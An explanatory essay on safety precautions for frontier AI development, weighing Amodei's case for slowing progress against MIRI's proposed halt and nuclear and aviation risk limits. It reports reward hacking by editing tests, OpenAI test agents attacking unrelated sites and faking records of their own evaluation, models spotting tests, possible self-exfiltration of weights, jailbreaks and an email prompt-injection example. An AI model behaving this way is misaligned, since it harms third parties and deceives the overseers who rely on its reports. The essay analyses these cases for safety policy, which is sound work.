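# Safety measures for developing frontier AI systems and the argument that they must be unprecedented

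## How frontier models are made and which precautions are usual

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Such models write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long computer tasks by themselves. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For years these companies did most of their safety work in the weeks before releasing a product, as much of the software industry does. By 2026 they were doing some of it during development. That summer, for example, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks while it secured the computing environments where the training ran, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Developers, researchers and governments now disagree about whether building these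 models requires precautions beyond any that software companies have taken before.

### Weights and agents

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights. People write the instructions in a conventional program, but software sets a network's weights through training. It feeds the network examples, measures how wrong the output is and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can do things for which nobody wrote a rule.

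A model's weights are for practical purposes the whole product, since anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without involving the company that paid for its training. Developers cannot read the weights as they would ordinary code. They understand the inner workings of their models poorly and learn what a model can do largely by trying it.

A model alone only turns an input into an output. To make it an agent, developers add software that lets it plan in steps and use tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. The agent receives a goal in ordinary language, then repeatedly acts and checks the result, with little supervision. A chatbot's error is a wrong sentence that a person may or may not believe, but an agent may delete a file or send a message by mistake before anyone can step in.

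### One model from plan to release

The main hazards are theft, accidents, misuse and loss of control. In a theft, an outsider or a disloyal employee copies the model's weights. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as when an agent damages a system it was supposed to repair. Misuse is harm that someone intentionally causes with a working model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the experts judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for such a scenario but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. They also warned that the evidence for hazards like this one, which depend on future capabilities, comes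 from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

**Planning.** Researchers and executives decide how large the next model will be and how much computing power to spend on it. There are no weights yet, so a thief could take only plans and research secrets. The planners do not know exactly what the model will be able to do. A model's overall error on its training task tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular abilities can improve suddenly. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples ranging from arithmetic to answering questions in Farsi, though it acknowledges that other researchers dispute these jumps. Even if the overall error fell perfectly smoothly, a company could not predict from it whether the finished model would be able to break into a bank's network.

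**Data and pretraining.** Staff and contractors first collect and clean large amounts of text and other material, and can remove some dangerous knowledge at this stage. In pretraining, the model then learns to predict what comes next across billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The engineers who run the machines can access the model during training. Some developers rent their chips, so another company is also involved. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests.

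Once a developer has trained a frontier model, the weights are worth stealing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running one costs vastly less, so many more people could misuse a frontier model than could build one. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, points out in a short January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that a company can end the risk from a model's use by no longer using it or by taking it off the market, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the company keeps the weights, even if it never trains the model further.

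Meta announced the language model LLaMA in February 2023 and let researchers apply for its weights. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. Theft would have a similar consequence to this leak, because no company can recall a file that strangers have downloaded.

In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks, and software adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect which of several answers people preferred or come from an automatic check of a proof or code. A model meant to work as an agent has to practise as one, so developers let it run code and use tools during training. If its training environment is not fully isolated, the model can affect other computers.

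The score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. If a programming task awards points for each automatic test the program passes, a model may earn full marks by repairing the program or by editing the tests so that they always report success. Editing the tests is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. If the exercise is isolated from the internet, this does little harm beyond wasting the exercise. If the model has live internet access, its unintended method may involve someone else's server. Training may also reinforce the behaviour, since it adjusts the model towards whatever scored well.

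Misalignment is the broader term for any case in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described reliably controlling a powerful model's behaviour as a largely unsolved technical problem. The problem was still open three years later, when OpenAI was expanding its work on reward hacking, deception and unauthorised actions, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*. The following month, the company paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

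Developers' own staff often use a model before customers see it, for example to write software or to do research on the next model. People outside the company may not know that the model exists. METR warned that employees could misuse it for ideological or practical reasons, and that the public has no say in how a few people use a very powerful system. It also warned that misaligned agents could sabotage research or copy their own weights to computers outside the company. METR described these dangers as possibilities and offered no recorded cases.

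**Release.** The developer combines the model with filters, tools and a user interface, and opens it to customers. Most leading companies keep the weights private and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights, which helps researchers and small firms but makes the safeguards easier to remove and prevents the developer from monitoring use. In either case, the number of people who can use the model rises from perhaps thousands to millions, and deliberate misuse by strangers becomes a daily occurrence. The model's abilities can also change after release, since customers may train it further on their own data, and better tools can make an agent more capable without any change to its weights.

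### The precautions usual until about 2024

Developers' main precaution was to test a nearly finished model shortly before release. Evaluators would check, for instance, whether it gave a novice useful help in developing a biological weapon. METR likened this to crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices, and considered it sensible where the danger comes mainly from customers or mass adoption. Testing also has limits that have little to do with timing, since nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything it might be able to do, and results from before release do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that by the end of 2025 it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

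Developers also used reinforcement learning to train their models to refuse dangerous requests, rewarding refusals and penalising answers that complied. This stops a good deal of casual misuse, but determined users have kept finding "jailbreaks", wordings that lead a model to do what its training discourages. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that the model reads on someone's behalf. Anderljung and colleagues describe an email that looks harmless to its recipient but contains a command for their AI assistant to send private data elsewhere. Some requests are harmful only because of their context. A request for persuasive copy reads the same whether it comes from a company's communications office or from a propagandist. Refusals have since become harder to get round, but in early 2026 users could still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

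Companies protected model weights with the sort of security that firms use for other valuable files. Anderljung and colleagues judged that many developers took significant measures, but expected well-resourced adversaries to make increasingly sophisticated attempts to steal the weights as models gained strategic importance. The history of computer security supports this expectation, since everyone from states to lone criminals has stolen assets of comparable value.

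After release, developers fixed problems that these measures had missed, when users complained or monitoring detected them. Many in the industry regarded this as a strength. The 2023 paper quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people before you discover" some of what a model can do. Some evidence supported this view. Users, not the developers' testers, discovered that a model reasons much better when asked to think step by step, and years after the first release of OpenAI's GPT-3, a user found a nonsense word that made it malfunction. Fixing faults after release works well when they are small, visible and reversible, but it does little against the misuse of weights that other people already have.

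### Frontier AI as a separate safety problem

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by 24 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, argues that the most capable models pose a problem that rules for particular industries cannot solve. A law on how hospitals or police forces may use AI, for example, would do nothing about a criminal who obtains the same model. Dangerous abilities may arise without anyone predicting or noticing them. Once a model is in broad use, its developer cannot be sure of preventing harm, because users keep looking for ways around the safeguards. Abilities also spread through open publication, imitation or theft. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Google's DeepMind had a model that outperformed it.

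Anderljung and colleagues wanted standards for any model that *could* have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, since many precautions have to begin before anyone knows whether it does. They conceded that this definition was too vague for a statute and that the models then in use did not appear to have such capabilities. Their minimum standards were risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts, rules for deciding on release, and monitoring afterwards. They listed assessing risk before training and avoiding large jumps in capability between generations only among the stricter standards that frontier models seemed likely to need later, and they called such practices nascent.

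OpenAI and other leading developers made voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, according to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*. That September, individual companies began publishing safety frameworks, which are policies that specify which capabilities require which precautions. OpenAI published its first version in December, with a scorecard that rates the level of risk in several areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Sixteen companies promised to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve had done so by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

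The frameworks differ a good deal, and the companies that write them can also rewrite them. All twelve contain safeguards for release, and eleven deal with the security of the weights. Only eight set conditions under which the company would halt development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of 2025, shows how the two stages relate: at its "High" level of capability the company must reduce the risks sufficiently before release, and only at the more extreme "Critical" level does it extend that demand to development, whether or not it plans to release the model. (Security controls apply during development at both levels.)

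The older precautions are concentrated at release, but several of the hazards now under discussion arise earlier. METR made this objection in January 2025. It thought testing before release was likely to be necessary, but observed that society demands strict security from nuclear developers and from laboratories that study dangerous pathogens long before anyone uses their work. OpenAI has since accepted part of the point, saying in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Tests in the last weeks before release come too late to prevent a thief from stealing the weights soon after pretraining, an agent from leaving its training environment during reinforcement learning, or an employee from misusing a model that has not been announced.

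## The argument that the usual precautions are not enough

A developer that guards its model during training, and not only before release, already does more than was usual in AI until about 2024. Many people who call for such precautions go further and say the precautions must be unprecedented. They use the word in different senses, and evidence for the claim in one sense may not support it in another.

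In its weakest sense, "unprecedented" means stricter than the precautions AI developers have taken so far. A company could meet that standard by copying a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens. In a stronger sense, it means stricter than the precautions in any industry, including nuclear power. Vesti.bg's *Преди да е станало твърде късно* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous, which implies this stronger sense. The precautions may also have to be of a new kind, because an AI system can interfere with them. Unlike a reactor core, which cannot alter the readings on its gauges, an AI agent with unrestricted access to a computer may be able to alter the logs its supervisors use to judge it.

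The argument for unprecedented precautions has six premises:

1. The worst outcomes would be vast and irreversible.
2. There may be no second attempt after a failure.
3. Developers do not understand well what their training produces.
4. The system can act, and may act differently when someone is testing it.
5. Harm can begin before release.
6. Capabilities grow faster than the knowledge needed to make them safe.

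### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, relied mostly on the last three in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In an earlier essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he had called progress in AI inexorable and compared it to a bus that people can steer but cannot stop. He still does not want to stop progress. By "pacing" he means that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm this.

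He gave two reasons for his change of mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because models had become better at helping to build the next generation. He saw this as the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build their own. It was beginning across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he feared that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

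Amodei's other reason was an attack in July 2026 by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were undergoing a cybersecurity test at the time. The economic damage was minimal, and Amodei was more concerned with the agents' behavior. They attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, gave up individual success for the sake of the group, and tried to break into the software that graded them. He thought it was a mistake to treat this as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

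Based on this incident, he worried that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a swarm of agents could become capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under remote control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The forecast assumes that capabilities will keep growing at the faster rate and that misalignment will stay about as bad as it was in July. Because it concerns what might become possible, it would hardly be refuted if no takeover happened in 2027. It also doesn't account for any improvement in containment, although OpenAI began securing its training environments that summer.

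Others had asked for a slowdown much earlier. According to Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?*, an open letter signed by Elon Musk called for a six-month pause in training in March 2023, but no pause followed. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time because nobody could have said how to use the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Studying them for these dangers, he wrote, felt like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show the failures researchers want to understand. He believes even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposes using the time to run operations with fewer mistakes, align models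 with human values, study their inner workings, and test them for longer.

This reasoning depends on when the delay comes. A slowdown in 2026 would give researchers more time with models that are worth studying but can't yet cause a catastrophe, whereas a pause in 2023 would only have moved the whole schedule back. The argument is weaker for precautions that don't require capable models, since companies could have spent 2023 improving their defences against theft, and governments could have drafted laws.

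Amodei's commitments were modest compared with the danger he described. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, points out that Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems but did not promise to slow its own training runs. Amodei took the idea of such evaluators from banking, where regulators' supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, so the measure would be unprecedented only in AI, even if every AI company adopted it.

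### Failures that nobody could undo

People could presumably rebuild after a swarm had taken over the internet, though the losses would be enormous. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are concerned about human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) think that humanity would probably survive AI-assisted wars, biological attacks and economic upheaval. They doubt that it would survive a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, if that AI were misaligned. Such a system might kill people deliberately, for instance to keep them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

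Estimates of how likely this is are based on opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. In the same year, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent. No such catastrophe has been observed, so these estimates reflect how worried well-informed people are and cannot be checked against past cases.

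The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the idea of intelligence behind these fears. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, by the blogger Alexander, quotes him as saying that people who expect doom treat intelligence as a quantity they can extrapolate from animals to humans and on to an all-knowing machine. Pinker holds that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he does not need the theory Pinker criticizes. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will at some point exceed humans.

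Alexander answers Pinker's doubt about the word, but not his point about experiments. An AI that was better than people at every intellectual task might still need months of trial and error to build a weapon or take over a power grid, and people could notice it in the meantime. Pinker's point is a reason to think a sudden catastrophe less likely, but it doesn't rule out a slower one.

The second premise is that there may be no second attempt, which is a stronger claim than irreversibility. A fatal accident is irreversible for its victims, but engineers can learn from it and make the next machine safer. Scher and colleagues argue that learning from failure in this way would not work for superintelligence, because the hardest alignment problems are likely to appear only when systems are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

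However, smaller failures may come first, and developers can learn from them. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and the attack on Hugging Face led to investigations and a pause in training. MIRI's researchers reply that developers have not managed to solve much easier problems. Jailbreaks and reward hacking persist, and models still lie to their users, despite developers' efforts. This record shows that developers do not always fix a problem after a warning, but not that the decisive failure will come without one. Nobody can yet say how closely the failures of weaker models resemble those of much stronger ones.

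If both premises are true, they support stricter precautions than those in any industry. Scher and colleagues observe that society already takes stringent measures, such as those in nuclear power, against risks that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. But the premises give no reason to think that the precautions must be of a new kind. A large asteroid could also end civilisation all at once, and astronomers can track it with ordinary telescopes because it does not try to evade them.

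### Models that developers do not understand

Developers cannot rule out a catastrophic failure by inspecting a model's hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, which Scher and colleagues describe as effectively opaque. Researchers can sometimes find features that correspond to certain inputs or outputs, but nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Nor can anyone give it a goal by editing the weights by hand. Amodei, whose company does a lot of this research, agrees that people understand only "a tiny fraction" of what goes on inside the models, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

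This kind of ignorance is common in other fields and often harmless. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, relying on its observed effects.

The recent incidents may also have an ordinary explanation. After its models broke into outside computers, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei attributes Anthropic's incidents partly to faulty training environments that the company failed to filter out. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers it politically irrelevant whether the hacks came from uncontrollable technology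 or plain negligence.

Whether the cause is negligence or a model with aims of its own is highly relevant to the choice of precautions. Competent staff and better checks can cure negligence, but they may not be enough against such a model. Both explanations can be true. A misconfigured environment explains how an agent could reach outside computers, but not why OpenAI's agents then attacked targets unrelated to their task.

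The comparison with aspirin also fails because a drug has the same effect on a patient whether or not anyone is running a trial. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and if one behaves well because it has recognised a test, more tests of the same type will only give its developer false reassurance. Franzen reports a related problem in the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents looked into altering the transcripts of their own evaluation and succeeded in faking some of the recorded actions. These agents were interfering with a test rather than behaving well because they had recognised one. Neither finding shows that a model has concealed a lasting dangerous aim.

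OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards to measure the most the agents could do, so the agents' conduct reveals little about how a finished product would act for customers. It is still relevant to development, because developers regularly remove safeguards when they measure a model's full abilities, and any precaution has to work then too.

A more hopeful objection is that AI can guard against AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* suggests that more advanced models may detect malicious activity better and have stronger safeguards. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that AI monitors can keep people in control, and that well-aligned systems can stay ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak does not expect this to succeed on the current path. It would require a cap on the rate of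 progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. Monitors are also trained with much the same methods as the models they check, so a fault in those methods could affect both.

Only the fourth of the six premises supports new kinds of precautions, and even these have precedents outside industrial safety. Banks guard against embezzlers, intelligence services against double agents, and network administrators against hackers who adapt to each defence. AI differs because the possible adversary is the product itself, which its maker can copy a thousand times and must keep improving to stay in business. Developers may therefore have more to learn from security and counterintelligence than from engineers who deal with passive hazards.

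### Harm during development

When METR warned in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before release, it had no recorded cases to cite. By September 2026 there were several. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face mainly to a research model that it had used only internally. Franzen, citing Reuters, adds that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a repository of software packages, two months earlier. These cases confirm what had been a reasonable guess, that harm can begin before release, at least for moderate harm.

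Some campaigners argue that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, rather than its deployment. Alex Amadori, who writes for ControlAI, a group that wants to prevent superintelligence, makes this argument in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*.

The incidents do not establish that much. The agents got out through a flaw in the system meant to isolate them, and the natural response is to repair it, which a company could do without slowing down the training of its models. The harm was also small, as Amodei concedes. On the other hand, Down To Earth points out that people insure their houses without waiting for a flood to prove the risk. Nobody had known about the flaw until the agents used it. Repairs are enough only as long as people find most of the flaws before the agents do, and this becomes harder as the agents get better at finding them.

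Precautions before release would be stricter than those AI developers have taken so far, but no stricter than those nuclear developers and pathogen laboratories already take.

### Capability and safety knowledge

People inside the companies make the strongest statements of the sixth premise. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published in 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that internal results led him to strongly expect that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He called for "extreme caution" and feared that no one was prepared. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They saw a real risk that capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. Tom's Hardware reports that Evan Hubinger, who has worked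 on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Critics have dismissed earlier warnings of this type as hype, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). A company that calls its product powerful enough to be dangerous is also advertising it, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. This suspicion applies more to the executives than to the staff. Coxon and Joe Benton, a member of a safety team, left Anthropic before they spoke out, and employees of rival firms signed the July letter together. Their sincerity does not make them right, however. Outsiders cannot check the internal results Pachocki relies on, and the letter's signatories wrote that it was hard to predict how much automated research would speed up progress.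 They asked governments to prepare the means for a slowdown, not to start one immediately.

A more serious objection is that capability and safety knowledge grow together. Better models make better research subjects, as Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies, and they can help with the research. Models have also become harder to trick into giving dangerous answers than they were in 2023. The reply is that safety researchers need time to learn from each new model, and companies that use AI to build AI leave them less time to do so. There is no agreed measure of safety knowledge to compare with the many measures of capability, so this premise remains a judgement, though a widespread one among those best placed to make it.

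The argument supports slowing down more than it supports any particular level of strictness. A deliberate slowdown would be new for the AI industry, but governments have restricted whole lines of dangerous research before. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear and chemical weapons as experience that countries could draw on.

### Whether careful work can make the risk small

Someone can accept all six premises and still disagree about what to do, because none of them is about whether precautions work. Amodei (2026) took up that question two months later in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the size of the risk depends on choices, although people often imagine AI as a throw of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and on how well its developer has tested them. The risk of people losing control of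 it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something seems wrong. He concluded that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

In a commentary on the second essay, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He grants that careless developers can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. But he finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build far more capable systems safely, or why the company would notice and stop if it could not. He asks for a much better safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. He would also like Amodei to say whether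 he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party, including China, took part. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would get ahead would not apply to such a pause, so his answer would show how much his position depends on his confidence in careful work.

The promise to stop is hard to assess from outside, and Anthropic had already weakened a related commitment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, who criticised the company over a draft bill, noted a change in the third version of its safety framework. According to Calvin, that version dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give sufficient assurance about the risks. In Amodei's favour, Mowshowitz accepts that the company has sometimes acted on its principles at substantial cost, for example by delaying a model called Mythos.

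Amodei has also given a much higher estimate, which Scher and colleagues cite, of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. This is consistent with a "very small" risk only if the higher figure includes a good chance that people will make the wrong choices. On that reading, he is optimistic about what careful developers could achieve but far less sure that all developers will be careful.

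MIRI takes the opposite position. Scher and colleagues believe that no company, regulator or international standards body knows how to align advanced AI, and that the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence until someone does. They propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that might last for decades. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful applications and would impose costs on industry, and that there is not yet the political will for it.

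Mowshowitz's objection to Amodei also applies to them. They say they will not fully defend the claim that developers are failing to solve alignment in time, and offer what they call general intuitions for why success is far from guaranteed. The persistence of jailbreaks and reward hacking supports their view, but these problems have been observed in systems far weaker than those they fear. Amodei cannot point to a safe superintelligence either. Both sides extrapolate from current models, and they disagree about whether care, time and good engineering can solve the remaining problems.

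### What follows if a premise fails

The claim that precautions must be stricter than those AI developers have taken holds even without most of the argument's premises. It requires little more than that harm can occur before a system is released and that agents can do serious damage. A sceptic who rejects claims about superintelligence, extinction and recursive self-improvement can still want OpenAI's test agents kept out of other companies' computers.

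The case for new kinds of precautions depends on two premises together, that developers cannot properly read a model's aims from its weights and that they cannot fully trust tests, because the model may act differently in them. If developers could read the aims, they could check them directly, and the unreliability of tests would matter much less. If tests were reliable, not understanding how a model works would be no more of a problem than it was for aspirin. Progress on either problem would therefore weaken this part of the argument, which does not depend on how bad the worst outcome could be.

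The case for slowing the whole field depends on the claim that capabilities are advancing faster than safety knowledge. If they aren't, developers may still need costly precautions but can take them without slowing down. Even if they are, a slowdown helps only if careful work can solve the safety problem. If nobody can solve it, the same six premises would support MIRI's halt rather than Amodei's pacing. Tom's Hardware objects that a slowdown by one company or country may also backfire if less responsible ones carry on.

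The claim that precautions must exceed those of every other industry is the most fragile. It fails if the worst outcomes are reversible, because existing standards for dangerous industries already address disasters as large as a botnet that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Irreversibility alone is not enough, since people reasonably ignore some conceivable ways for the world to end. Supporting the claim also requires showing that the probability of an irreversible outcome is too high to accept, and comparing the risk with the level that the strictest industries already achieve.

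## How small the risk should be, compared with nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear power and aviation are among the most tightly regulated industries, and regulators in both have put numbers on the risks they will accept. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as a reactor or an airliner could start from these numbers. But the numbers apply to narrower events than most people assume, and the regulators do not treat meeting them as proof of safety.

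### Reactors

A reactor suffers core damage when it loses cooling and its fuel overheats. The US benchmark for such accidents is a frequency of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. A hundred reactors running exactly at this level would have, on average, one core damage accident per century. Most of these accidents should not harm the public, because a containment building is meant to hold in the radioactive material.

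American regulators worked without any such number for decades. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2025, Congress required "adequate protection" of the public in 1954 but left regulators to decide what that meant. Because nobody could yet calculate the probability of an accident, regulators assumed unfavourable conditions and relied on several layers of protection, so that one would hold if another failed. In 1975, a government study introduced a method for estimating the risk of a whole plant. Analysts trace the ways an accident could unfold, such as a pump stopping and its backup failing to start, and combine the probabilities of the steps.

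Shortly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Commission's advisory committee recommended numerical goals, and in 1980 it proposed a trial set that included 1 in 10,000 for a large-scale fuel melt. The committee thought it would be hard to demonstrate a much lower frequency with very high confidence because of complications such as sabotage and earthquakes. It therefore proposed a separate limit on how often a melt should lead to a large release of radioactivity.

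The Commission adopted the 1 in 10,000 figure for a two-year trial in 1983, then left it out of its final policy in 1986. The final policy sets two goals for harm to people. For someone living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents, and the plant should not add more than 0.1 percent to the local risk of dying of cancer. In 1990 the Commission brought back the 1 in 10,000 figure for core damage as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". It also decided that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. Its advisers later asked it to make the benchmark a fundamental goal, and it refused in 2000, according to the transcript of an NRC meeting.

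The nearest nuclear equivalent of a one-in-a-million limit on catastrophe is a guideline in the 1986 policy, which suggested that a large release of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The regulator's staff spent several years trying to define "large release", but gave up in 1993 after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the two health goals.

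### Airliners

The best-known risk figure in aviation is one in a billion per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft manufacturers from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, applies this figure separately to each "catastrophic failure condition", which is a particular failure of the aircraft's systems that would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The figure is easily mistaken for the acceptable chance of a crash overall.

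British regulators arrived at the figure through their work on Concorde, which began in the 1960s:

1. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours.
2. They roughly estimated that 10 percent of these accidents came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one in 10 million hours for all system failures together.
3. Checking every hazard against a shared limit proved onerous, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions.
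4. They gave each condition an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion hours.

The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a rate four times as high, at four system-related accidents per 10 million hours. It says regulators chose the limit of one in 10 million to make flying safer, while the FAA says the limit roughly matched what regulators believed the existing rate to be. Either way, the figure combines a rate of actual accidents with a convenient guess about the number of ways an aircraft can fail.

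Manufacturers cannot fly a new aircraft for billions of hours before selling it, so they start from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation is wrong if a single fire or design error can disable both systems, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for such shared causes of failure. Its rules also forbid designs in which a single failure would lead to catastrophe.

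Meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can still happen. The FAA adds that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". Manufacturers use these values alongside engineering judgement, and only for hazards they can treat statistically. An AI company that adopted the one-in-a-billion figure but let a single mistake cause a disaster would not be following the more important half of the standard.

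### Proposals for AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) drew on these and other industries to work out how such limits might apply to AI. They define a risk threshold as a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. For example, one threshold could be that releasing a model must not raise the probability of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. The companies' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are based on what a model can do. A model might cross one by giving usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, whether or not anyone is likely to act on them.

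Koessler and colleagues want companies to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit without further precautions. That level would become the capability threshold. The company would then base its decisions mainly on capability tests, which are much more reliable than risk estimates. US nuclear regulators also use risk limits indirectly, to decide which safety measures are adequate.

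Fixing a limit in advance prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let the company compare dangers as different as cyberattacks and engineered diseases and spend its safety budget accordingly. But a company that must meet a limit has a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors each judge only one step of an attack, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

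Their main reservation is that nobody can yet estimate these risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from, the most serious harms would be rare, and companies and governments each hold information the other lacks. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until estimates improve. Crossing a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or run further tests. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the thresholds, because doing so means deciding how much to value a human life and how cautious to be under uncertainty.

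How severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic is also open to dispute. The first version of Anthropic's safety framework gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objects that such numbers lack rigorous justification and that a developer could argue for a higher threshold to escape stricter rules. The framework also counted only harm that a single model directly caused. Several models could each stay below a limit but together exceed it, much as the risks from a hundred individually acceptable failure conditions add up in an aircraft.

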